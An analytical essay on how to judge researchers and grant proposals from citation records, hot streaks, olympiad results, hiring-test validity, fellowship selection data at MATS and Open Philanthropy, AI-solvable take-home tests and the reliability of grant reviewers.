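Forecasts from Q also assume that Q never changes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* tests this on 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. Each of a scientist's three most-cited papers is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers, as the Q model predicts. But the top two are 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be if the papers were in random order, which a constant Q can't explain.

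The study's alternative model gives each person a usual level of impact and a higher level during a hot streak, which has a start and end date. In the model's fit to real careers, 90% of scientists have at least one streak, and 68% of those have only one. A streak typically lasts about 3.7 years, and its median length is a fifth of the career. It is equally likely to start with any paper, and scientists don't publish more during it.

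The clustering of top papers is firmer evidence than the 90% figure, because a procedure that can place a streak wherever it fits best may count a run of good luck as a streak. But the clustering may have a mundane cause, since one successful idea often leads to several papers, and people who cite one tend to cite the others.

Sinatra and colleagues found Q stable between the two halves of a career, but their test could easily miss a hot streak. Suppose a streak doubles the citations of ten papers in a career of 50, and all ten fall in the same half. That raises the half's geometric mean citation count by about 32%. Luck alone typically makes two halves of 25 papers differ by about as much.

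All this makes a person's best paper a poor basis for hiring. By the Q model's estimates, luck alone typically gives the best of a scientist's ten papers more than four times as many citations as their median paper. The paper may also come from a streak that has ended. If streaks last four years and others take two years to recognize a paper, half of the streaks will have ended by the time an employer hears of the work.

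The latest paper is more up to date, but it is only one paper. A weak one is little reason to dismiss the researcher, because a hot streak is as likely to begin with the next paper as with any other. If a researcher has written three papers, will eventually write 28, and will have one streak, there is a nearly 90% chance that it has not started yet. An average over all of someone's papers is a better guide than either the best or the latest, perhaps with extra weight on the last few years if several recent papers are good.

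In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of a coming hot streak by comparing what people worked on before and during one. They sorted each scientist's papers by topic and scored how widely the work was spread, from 0 if all the papers were on one topic to 1 if each was on a different one. For example, four papers split evenly between two topics score 0.5. Scientists' scores were unusually high before a streak and unusually low during it. Scientists also tended to work in smaller teams before a streak and larger ones during it.

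Scientists were 19% more likely than the baseline to start a streak after a period of exploring several topics followed by a period of focus. They were less likely to start one if they explored without then focusing, or focused without having explored. The 19% increase is relative, so a baseline of 10% would rise to about 12%, which is a small difference when choosing between two people. Focus may also be a result of the streak, since a scientist who finds a good idea has good reason to keep working on it. Still, the finding by Liu and colleagues gives employers a reason not to hold a varied early record against someone.

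### Signals from school

Some signals are available long before a first paper. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. The earlier version that Daniel and Todd quote linked each extra point to 4.5% more citations and 2.6% more mathematics publications, or about 29% more publications for ten points. Points on the hardest problems were particularly informative.

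This difference arises partly because high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only about 22% of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics. The medals don't seem to have helped, because contestants who just reached the medal cutoff did no measurably better later than those who just missed it, though these estimates are imprecise. The difference therefore probably reflects ability and training more than the advantages of having won a medal.

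Opportunity mattered too. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. An employer who looks only at publications would underrate many contestants from low-income countries.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaulé and Jiang, 2024) compares the olympiads in five subjects. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics won a major science prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the best of the universities examined. Contestants in the informatics olympiad, the closest to AI research, had won only ten such prizes in any field, and biology contestants had won none. Those two contests began around 1990, so their contestants have had less time to win them.

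These results can support opposite conclusions about how well olympiads predict major prizes. A gold medal in mathematics greatly raises the chance of winning one, but about 98% of the gold medallists never did, and 95% of the prize winners had never competed in any of the five olympiads.

Research on gifted adolescents leads to a similar conclusion. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed people who scored in the top 1% on ability tests at about age 12. Such children are more likely than others to become exceptional adults, although many do not. Daniel and Todd add that several predictors of performance, including general mental ability in many fields, seem to keep working among the very highest scorers.

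### Why top adults can look like late starters

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict all this. The review covers 19 data sets on 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, sport, chess and other professions. One of its main findings is that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people. In sport, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. Nearly 90% of all those who competed internationally at either level did so at only one.

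Early success can still be a strong signal. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally, and that 180 of them and 463 of the other 99,000 do so as adults. Both percentages then match the real ones. The successful juniors are 38 times as likely as the others to succeed as adults (18% against 0.47%), but they make up only 28% of the successful adults because there are so few of them. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that real junior internationals have 49 times the odds of reaching the top level as adults. A programme that wants to reach most future stars therefore has to consider many people without early success, even though a junior star is the better choice when there is only one place to fill.

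Some of their overlap figures exaggerate the difference. They combine the gifted-adolescent study with other data and report that children in the top 1% for ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. But the adult group is five times as large, so even if every gifted child had become a top earner, 80% of the people in the two groups would have been in only one of them. Salary is also a poor proxy for exceptional scientific work.

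They also claim that among the very best adults, those who went furthest had started more slowly. Before their awards, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower early citation rankings than 1,595 nominees who never won. German laureates were less likely than winners of the country's top science award to have had a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become professors. At age 14, chess players who later ranked in the world's top three were rated 62 points lower than those who later ranked fourth to tenth, though this comparison included only 24 players.

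Studying only the winners can produce such patterns in two ways, the first of which is restriction of range. If early and adult performance correlate at 0.5 across a whole population and both are normally distributed, the correlation among the top 1% of adults is only about 0.18, because those adults differ so little from one another. With a true correlation of 0.18, a sample of 24 people would show a negative correlation about one time in five. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes how weak correlations among experts led some researchers to conclude that cognitive ability plays no role in expertise.

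The correlation can even reverse when scientists can enter the group in more than one way. Suppose that of 1,000 scientists, 100 do outstanding work both early and late, 100 only early, 100 only late and 700 never. Among all 1,000, 50% of those with an outstanding start also do outstanding late work, compared with 12.5% of the rest. Among only the 300 who do outstanding work at some point, the figure is still 50% for those with an outstanding start, but it is 100% for the others, because otherwise they would not be in the group. Prize nominees may be a group like this, if some are nominated because of early fame and others because of a late discovery.

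Critics make this argument against the review. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard, who calls the negative slope among elite performers "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports that selection alone weakens or reverses predictors, both in simulations and in data that follow chess players and athletes over time. The size of the effect depends heavily on how narrowly researchers define the elite.

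Güllich and colleagues had already argued that a statistical artefact could not explain a negative relation. This holds for simple restriction of range, which weakens a correlation but reverses it only by chance in a small sample. It doesn't hold when people can qualify for the group being studied in several ways, because that kind of selection can produce a negative relation. Their data can't show that a slow start helps anyone, and don't justify the advice to treat above-average but not top early performance as the better sign of potential.

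An employer may nevertheless see the same reversal in a shortlist. Applicants without early prizes had to impress in some other way to be shortlisted, so prizes may predict little within that group. This doesn't make prizes a bad sign among all applicants.

### Narrow failures

Selection also complicates the evidence on early setbacks. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists who narrowly missed the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won it. They applied between 1990 and 2005, and the grant was worth about $1.3 million over five years. The two groups had looked alike beforehand, and the scientists in each group who stayed active published about the same number of papers per person over the next ten years.

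In the first five years, 16.1% of papers by those who narrowly failed were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of papers by those who narrowly succeeded. The gap was similar in the next five years.

However, this comparison covers only people who kept applying for or receiving grants from the agency. One narrow failure raised an applicant's chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's records by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weakest scientists left, the rest would look better on average even if they had learned nothing from failing.

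Wang and colleagues dealt with this by removing narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners who turned out to have the fewest highly cited papers but the most papers overall, which raised the remaining winners' success rate as much as possible. Those who had narrowly failed were still ahead. This is plausible because, roughly calculated, removing 11% of the winners' papers, none of them highly cited, would raise the winners' rate from 13.3% to only about 15%.

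The departure of weaker scientists is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the evidence that failure itself improves people's work is not strong. In the analysis that best isolates cause and effect, the gains were only just statistically significant. Wang and colleagues tested several explanations, such as new collaborators, institutions and topics, and none accounted for the gap. The Dutch early-career grants showed no such effect on citations. The finding is also not a reason to reject promising people, since some of those who left might have done excellent work. It suggests funders should not count one narrow rejection against an applicant who has carried on.

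### Short records in AI safety

Few people in AI safety have a long enough record for any of these forecasts. Most authors have only one paper, and most safety papers at the main conferences are so recent that they will not have ten-year citation counts until the mid-2030s. Even if citations in AI safety behaved as they do in physics, counts from the first year or two would be less informative about Q than full counts.

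Hot streaks make short records even harder to interpret. Someone who has written several excellent papers in their first three years in the field may be exceptional, or may have been in a typical hot streak the whole time. An organization deciding whether to give them a permanent post or a large team should allow for the possibility that their later work will be weaker, and expect that some colleagues with modest records have not had their streak yet.

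Many entrants come from other fields and bring longer records. A physicist with 20 papers has a fairly well-measured Q in physics, but nobody has tested whether it carries over to AI safety. Q may partly reflect a scientist's institution or subfield, and a newcomer leaves both behind. Changing fields should not count against anyone. Nobel laureates had worked in more disciplines than winners of national awards had. Selection could explain that too, but it at least shows that people with varied careers can reach the highest level of achievement.

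School competition results are most useful for judging applicants who have published nothing. Three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in olympiads, but nobody has compared olympiad scores with later work in AI safety. A high score is good evidence that someone can solve hard, well-defined problems quickly. Olympiads don't test the ability to choose which problem to work on or to judge whether a result means what it seems to mean, and much of safety research consists of these tasks. For most applicants, an employer will learn more from reading their one or two papers closely and asking which parts they did themselves than from counting citations or prizes.

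## Work samples, trial periods and other ways to select researchers

When applicants have short records, an employer can test them. Candidates do part of the job in a work-sample test, or the whole job for weeks or months in a trial period. Interviews and references are cheaper. The value of each method depends on its predictive validity (the correlation between a selection measure and later performance) and on how much performance varies between people.

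### What a better test is worth

Suppose that applicants' performance is log-normal with spread σ, and that test scores correlate at r with the logarithm of performance. If an employer hires the top fraction p of scorers, then

average hire / average applicant = Φ(rσ − z) / p

Here z is the score, in standard deviations above the mean, that only a fraction p of applicants exceed. The numerator is the hires' share of all applicants' performance, as in the earlier formula for the impact of the most-cited 1%, but with test scores in place of citations. Dividing by p gives the hires' average performance as a multiple of the average applicant's. For the top 10%, z is 1.28, so with σ = 1 and r = 0.3 the hires account for Φ(−0.98), or 16% of the total, and perform 1.6 times as well as the average applicant.

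| Spread of performance | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | Perfect test (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| σ = 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| σ = 2 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 7.6 |

A better test helps more when the tail is heavier. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 0.2 of an average applicant's performance per hire at σ = 0.5, but 1.4 at σ = 2. Attracting ten times as many applicants would help about as much. An employer who kept the weaker test but hired the top 1% instead of the top 10% would get 2.1 times the average applicant's performance per hire at σ = 1 and 4.2 times at σ = 2.

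At high σ, a few hires produce most of the gain. With σ = 2 and r = 0.3, the average hire achieves 2.5 times as much as the average applicant, but the median hire achieves only about 40% as much as the average applicant. An organization that hires one or two people will usually not see the benefit of its test, even if the test works as well as expected.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) use an older formula in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. It calculates the gain as r times the standard deviation of performance times the hires' average standardized test score. In managerial and professional jobs, they put the standard deviation of output at 48% of the average. If an employer hires the top 10% of scorers, who average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, a test with r = 0.5 raises output by 0.5 × 0.48 × 1.75, or 42%. A log-normal distribution with the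 same relative spread gives 46%. The older formula is adequate for ordinary professional jobs but understates the gain where the tail is heavy.

### How well the common methods predict performance

Schmidt and Hunter summarized 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. Work-sample tests ranked highest, with a validity of 0.54. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives lower estimates for most methods and ranks them differently. The table shows some of the methods, and its last column gives the validity that each one exceeds in about nine out of ten settings.

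| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Exceeded in nine of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored using data on past employees | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
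| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Trial period | 0.44 | – | – |
| Reference check | 0.26 | – | – |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by a fixed guide. Structured interviews now rank first in average validity, but their validity ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66. At σ = 1, an employer who hires the top-scoring 10% would get people 1.4 times as good as the average applicant if the interview's validity is 0.18, and 2.7 times as good if it is 0.66. How carefully an employer designs its interview may therefore matter more than whether it chooses an interview or a work sample.

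Combining selection methods works better than using any one alone. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculated in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that six methods together reach a validity of 0.61. Without the mental ability test, the validity falls only to 0.56.

### The dispute over restricted range

Part of the revision concerns a statistical correction. Employers want to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants, but researchers can measure performance only among people who got the job. If an employer hires the top half of scorers, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is only 60% of that among all applicants, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. The usual correction would then raise an observed correlation of 0.30 to about 0.46.

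About 80% of the studies, however, gave the test to existing employees hired by some other method. That method restricts the range of their test scores only to the extent that it correlates with the test. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation usually stays above 90% of its original value, and the correction raises 0.30 only to about 0.33. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers took the large correction from the first kind of study and applied it to both.

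Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction can also matter among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can if the old and new selection methods correlate above 0.7 and the employer hired at most one in ten applicants, but they consider this combination rare. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they favour a correction whenever the necessary information exists.

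Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading" because it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones. They also object that it ranks abilities alongside methods, even though a method such as an interview may measure mental ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections don't concern their rule about when to correct figures. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still support using mental ability tests in hiring.

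Bobko and colleagues are right that small differences in the ranking, such as 0.42 against 0.40, mean little. But their main objection hardly affects work samples. Schmidt and Hunter noted that they could not correct their work-sample estimate of 0.54 for restricted range, so its fall to 0.33 must come mainly from newer data. Newer data have also lowered the estimate for mental ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the validity of these tests at 0.22 in studies from this century.

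Very little of this evidence concerns researchers, and none of it concerns AI safety. The older mental ability studies came largely from manufacturing. Schmidt and Hunter reported a higher validity for mental ability in professional and managerial jobs (0.58) than in unskilled ones (0.23), so averages across all jobs may understate its value for choosing researchers. However, these figures predate the revision.

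A more serious problem is that most studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and a scale from 1 to 10 cannot show that one person achieved a hundred times as much as another. If ratings correlate at 0.5 with the logarithm of a researcher's true impact, and interviews predict impact only through the qualities supervisors notice, then an interview's validity of 0.42 for ratings becomes 0.21 for impact. At σ = 2, the 10% of candidates who interview best would have 1.9 times the impact of the average applicant, on average, instead of 3.3 times.

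### How AI safety organizations test applicants

Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes Open Philanthropy's search for analysts who would work across all its causes, including AI. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests and an interview. The foundation then invited 17 people to a paid three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one applicant whose test results were so good that it didn't require a trial.

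More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the foundation's mission, but the staff found it hard to tell who would do the job well. In most cases, they could not judge a candidate's fit well until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that even a better process would let them judge fit in much less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was new to the foundation, so it had no finished examples to show candidates or to judge them against.

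Some of the work tests came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. The staff found these fairer and more reliable, but less relevant to the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer to the work, but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the rejected candidates could have excelled at the foundation. He does not compare test scores with later performance, and a comparison across only five hires would have shown little.

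The fellowship programme MATS selects on a larger scale. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Received an invitation to a work test or interview, or a ranking | 519 | 24% |
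| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The largest cut came before any mentor looked at the applications. A language model graded applicants' materials. In the main track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Mentors then assessed the remaining applicants with their own questions, work tests and interviews.

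### Test scores and later performance at MATS

MATS has also compared its selection measures with fellows' later performance, which few organizations in the field have done publicly. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a timed commercial coding test in three earlier cohorts. An applicant who got in had a 70% to 78% chance of having outscored one who didn't. Among fellows, however, test scores had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 with mentors' later ratings.

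Only people who were admitted have ratings, and this restricted range could hide some of the test's validity. Suppose the test correlates at 0.3 with performance among all applicants, and the overall basis for admission correlates at 0.4 with the test and at 0.5 with performance. The 0.4 is roughly what the first two cohorts' figures imply. If the programme admits the top 12%, the test's correlation with performance falls to about 0.16 among those admitted. The average correlation observed was about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. So selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, although the test could still help screen out very weak programmers.

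In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores received lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission (correlations between −0.14 and −0.33). Selection may also explain this, because fellows with weak coding scores, like shortlisted applicants without early prizes, probably had to impress in some other way to be selected.

Other information from the applications helped somewhat more. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the application features together explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. These figures are too high because each analysis had only 55 to 67 fellows. In the later two cohorts, which had about nine features each, replacing the features with random numbers would still appear to explain around 15%. After a standard adjustment, the features explain roughly nothing in the first cohort,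 23% in the second and 12% in the third. MATS concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

References seem to add little to what reviewers already know. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for 54 fellows without one. Knowing whether a fellow had such a reference did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. The comparison covers only who wrote the references, so their content could still be informative, particularly if a former supervisor describes which parts of a joint project the applicant did.

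MATS also tried to measure research taste directly, by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Among the 393 test-takers covered in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of those in the test's top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. The scores were almost unrelated to MATS's main score (a correlation of 0.03) but predicted mentors' rankings about as well, so using both should work better than using either alone. However, mentors' rankings don't directly measure the quality of applicants' research, and mentors may have seen the test results.

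Two sensible tests can also rank the same applicants differently. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a group within MATS that gives applicants a five-hour research engineering task. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, scores on this task correlated at only 0.05 with MATS's main score among the 87 people who completed it, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed earlier stages, so the correlation among all applicants is probably higher.

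Even the mentors' ratings are only a proxy. MATS (2026) found that fellows whom mentors rated highly on one quality tended to get high ratings on the others, which suggests that mentors were recording a general impression. The average rating also stayed nearly the same between cohorts when MATS changed its selection process. This might mean that the changes made little difference, or that mentors judge fellows against others in the same cohort.

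### What selection costs applicants and employers

Applicants put in much of the time that selection takes. *Applying to MATS* estimates that the general application form takes one to two hours, which adds up to 2,200 to 4,400 hours for the summer 2026 applicants, or 17 to 35 hours per offer. The 87 people who finished the five-hour task spent another 435 hours on it, and six received offers from the group that set it. Open Philanthropy's trial took 36 person-months and led to four hires.

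Long trials also exclude people who can't leave a job, move house or get a visa. Open Philanthropy tried to reduce this problem by offering a salary, health insurance, housing help and three months' severance pay. Fewer than 1% of applicants withdrew, which Muehlhauser found reassuring. But that figure leaves out people who never applied because the process looked too demanding, and its denominator includes everyone who left at an early stage. Five of the 17 people invited to the trial did not take part. One applicant was hired without doing the trial, which explains at most one of those five.

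Any imperfect test rejects many of the best candidates. If test scores correlate with performance at r = 0.5 and an employer takes the top 10% of scorers, it rejects about two thirds of the people who would have been the top 10% of performers. At r = 0.3, it rejects nearly four fifths. Even if the employer uses the weaker test only to remove the bottom half of scorers, it loses 29% of those top performers. A quick first screen should therefore have a low cut-off. MATS recommends one near the 30th or 40th percentile at the mentor stage, because mentors almost never ranked anyone who scored lower. A low cut-off saves mentors' time, but their rankings can't show how well the people below it would have done.

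Short tests also measure only some of the skills that research requires. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people achieve for a short time while someone is watching, from typical performance over a long period, which also depends on sustained effort. A two-hour coding task measures maximum performance on a problem someone else has chosen. A researcher may spend months on a project, and dropping a poor question early can matter more than coding fast, but a timed test doesn't measure that judgment. An employer can assess it better by giving candidates a week of paid work on an open question and asking them to explain what they chose not to do.

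### AI models and take-home tests

Capable AI models have made take-home tests much less informative. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Hume described how this happened to a test he had designed at Anthropic for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on specialized chips. The job isn't safety research, but AI safety organizations face the same problem with the tasks they give applicants for research engineering roles.

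Anthropic gave candidates four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and let them use AI, as they would at work. Over 1,000 people took the test, and it helped the company hire dozens of engineers. Several of its best performers came straight from an undergraduate degree, so a selection process based on experience might have missed them. Hume gives examples like these but doesn't report a correlation between scores and later performance.

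By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Anthropic's Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume's second version of the task started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human result within two hours.

Hume considered banning AI, but a ban would be hard to enforce and would make the test less like the job. He also considered requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone, but people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, so the best strategy might have been to watch Claude work. He then tried another realistic problem, based on one of the harder tasks he had done at Anthropic, and Claude solved that too.

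The third version uses puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language for which models have little relevant training. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but the puzzles no longer resemble the job. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have", Hume writes. That could be a serious loss, because the top methods in Sackett and colleagues' ranking are those closest to the job. Abstract puzzles may work more like mental ability tests, which have lower average validity. Anthropic has also released stronger models since, and they may be able to solve the puzzles.

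In MATS's research-taste test, reviewers marked 24 of the 393 applicants as having cheated with AI tools. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average of the 55 people in the top category. If nobody had caught them, they would have made up about 30% of the two groups combined. Mentors ranked only three of them. MATS now recommends a more explicit policy on AI use, partly because reviewers seem to penalize applications that read as machine-written even though applicants don't know the rule.

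Employers can watch candidates work, ask them to defend their choices in a structured interview, or let them use AI and judge how well they direct it and check its results. Claude models have also solved the questions Hume wrote for live interviews, but an interviewer can at least see who is answering. Hume says his team's work is now largely difficult debugging, system design and checking results, all of which are hard to test objectively in a short time.

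Supervised projects lasting several weeks can test these skills, and a fellowship lets a future employer see such a project without paying for it. But if employers rely more on fellowships and on recommendations from people they know, outsiders will find it harder to get noticed. Even with blind grading, 90% of the 58 applicants who did best on Open Philanthropy's work tests in 2018 had heard about the job through several sources in its existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach.

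## Grant evaluation when outcomes are very unequal

If each grant independently has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a great success, a funder who makes 50 grants has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of having no great successes. For a 95% chance of at least one, the funder would need to make about 150 grants. A short track record is therefore weak evidence about a funder's judgement.

Comparing two funders doesn't help much either. Suppose a second funder is twice as good, so that one in 25 of its grants is a great success. After 50 grants each, the better funder has more great successes 61% of the time, the two are tied 21% of the time, and the worse funder has more 18% of the time.

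Real grants are also not independent. Many AI safety projects rest on the same assumption, for instance that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. Suppose all of a funder's projects share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being right, and each has a 4% chance of success if it is right and none if it is wrong. The average success rate is still one in 50, but the chance of no successes in 50 grants rises to 56%.

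### How well reviewers forecast results

Large public funders have made enough grants to test their reviewers' forecasts, though none of these tests covers AI safety. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is best. Two economists linked the scores of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 to the resulting papers. Citations were very unequal, with a median of 116 per grant and a mean of 291. If citations followed a log-normal distribution with that ratio of mean to median, σ would be about 1.4 and the top 1% of grants would receive about 17% of all citations.

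Among applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions, a review score 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the 1% most cited. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that they would not have learned from a CV.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that range, scores explained only about 1% of the variance in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was paired with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out from the rest, and even among those with a perfect score, 17%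 produced no citations.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Fang and colleagues also found that each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. If the average grant in their sample had 291 citations, the expected number is about 380 for a grant with a score of 0 and about 190 for one with a score of 20. Individual grants varied so much (a standard deviation of about 600 citations) that even this twofold difference explains almost none of the variance. The true difference is probably smaller, because citation habits and funding cut-offs both changed over the period. The economists compared similar applicants in the same year and panel, and their results imply a fall of about 27% between scores of 0 and 20. Scores like these are useful to a funder making thousands of grants, but they are little help in predicting which of two good proposals will do better.

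Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither shows what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

### Why reviewers disagree about good proposals

Reviewers can't all be accurate if they disagree with each other. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had experienced reviewers score 25 proposals and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. They estimated that none of the variance in scores came from differences between proposals, which means that a single review had a reliability of zero. A news release about the study, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), describes one cause, which is that each reviewer was consistent but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

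Reviewers who discussed grant applications persuaded others on their own panel, but different panels still reached different conclusions. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, agreement reached 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them.

All 25 proposals had won NIH funding, however, which puts them in roughly the top 18%. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer. The reliability of an average over n reviewers is

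Rₙ = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of one. With three reviewers, 0.34 becomes 0.61.

Reviewers agree less when proposals span a restricted range of quality, just as a restricted range lowers the measured validity of hiring tests. Suppose proposals have a true quality between 0 and 100, and reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 20. A reviewer picks the better proposal 98% of the time when comparing a 90 with a 30, but only 57% of the time when comparing a 90 with an 85. If impact is heavy-tailed, the 90 may still have several times the impact of the 85.

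Restricted range may not fully explain the low agreement among reviewers. If the NIH had picked the top 18% of applications perfectly, the reliability of a single review among them would fall from 0.34 to about 0.10, within the 0 to 0.14 range that fits Pier and colleagues' data. If the NIH had picked them using the average of three ordinary reviews, reliability would fall only to about 0.21, which is above that range. Erosheva and colleagues report that reliability drops almost to zero even among the top 70% of applications, but they chose that group using the same scores whose agreement they measured, which exaggerates the drop. Agreement was also low in an experiment where 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which had been rejected.

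*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar contrast at another funder. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance accounts for part of this gap, because when top scores are rare, even two people who score at random will agree on most rejections.

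*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest study of reviewer agreement, draws on 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. The funders use 3 to 5 reviewers per application but would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so replacing unusually harsh or lenient ones would do little to improve agreement. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement between experts assessing proposals for European research fellowships, even before they discussed them.

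Most of these findings are consistent with the view that reviewers can reject clearly weak proposals and perhaps recognize a few exceptional ones, but cannot rank the many good proposals in between. The TASTE study also fits this view, since its ten AI safety researchers agreed little about proposals that had already passed a filter.

### When to concentrate money on a few grantees

A heavy tail is a reason to give large sums to a few people only if the funder can tell in advance which people will have the most impact, and if those people can still use more money well.

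Suppose a grantee who receives x units of money produces v × √x units of value, where v is how promising the grantee looks beforehand, so four times the money produces only twice the value. The best split makes the last unit of money add the same value for every grantee, which here means giving each grantee money in proportion to v². The table shows a funder with 100 units of money and 100 candidates. One is a star, and each of the other 99 has v = 1.

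| How promising the star looks | Value if the star gets everything | Value of an even split | Value of the best split | Star's share in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 times | 30 | 102 | 104 | 8% |
| 10 times | 100 | 109 | 141 | 50% |
| 30 times | 300 | 129 | 316 | 90% |

If all the candidates look the same, giving all the money to one of them wastes 90% of the possible value. This is true even if one candidate will turn out to be a thousand times as good as the rest, because the funder doesn't know which. If the best candidate looks three times as good as the others, the best split is hardly better than an even split. Only a very large visible difference justifies giving most of the money to one candidate.

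Diminishing returns may not start with the first dollar. A group that needs $1 million of computing power for an experiment can't run it with $100,000. A funder with $1 million would therefore achieve more by giving it all to one such group than by splitting it among ten, even if all ten look equally good.

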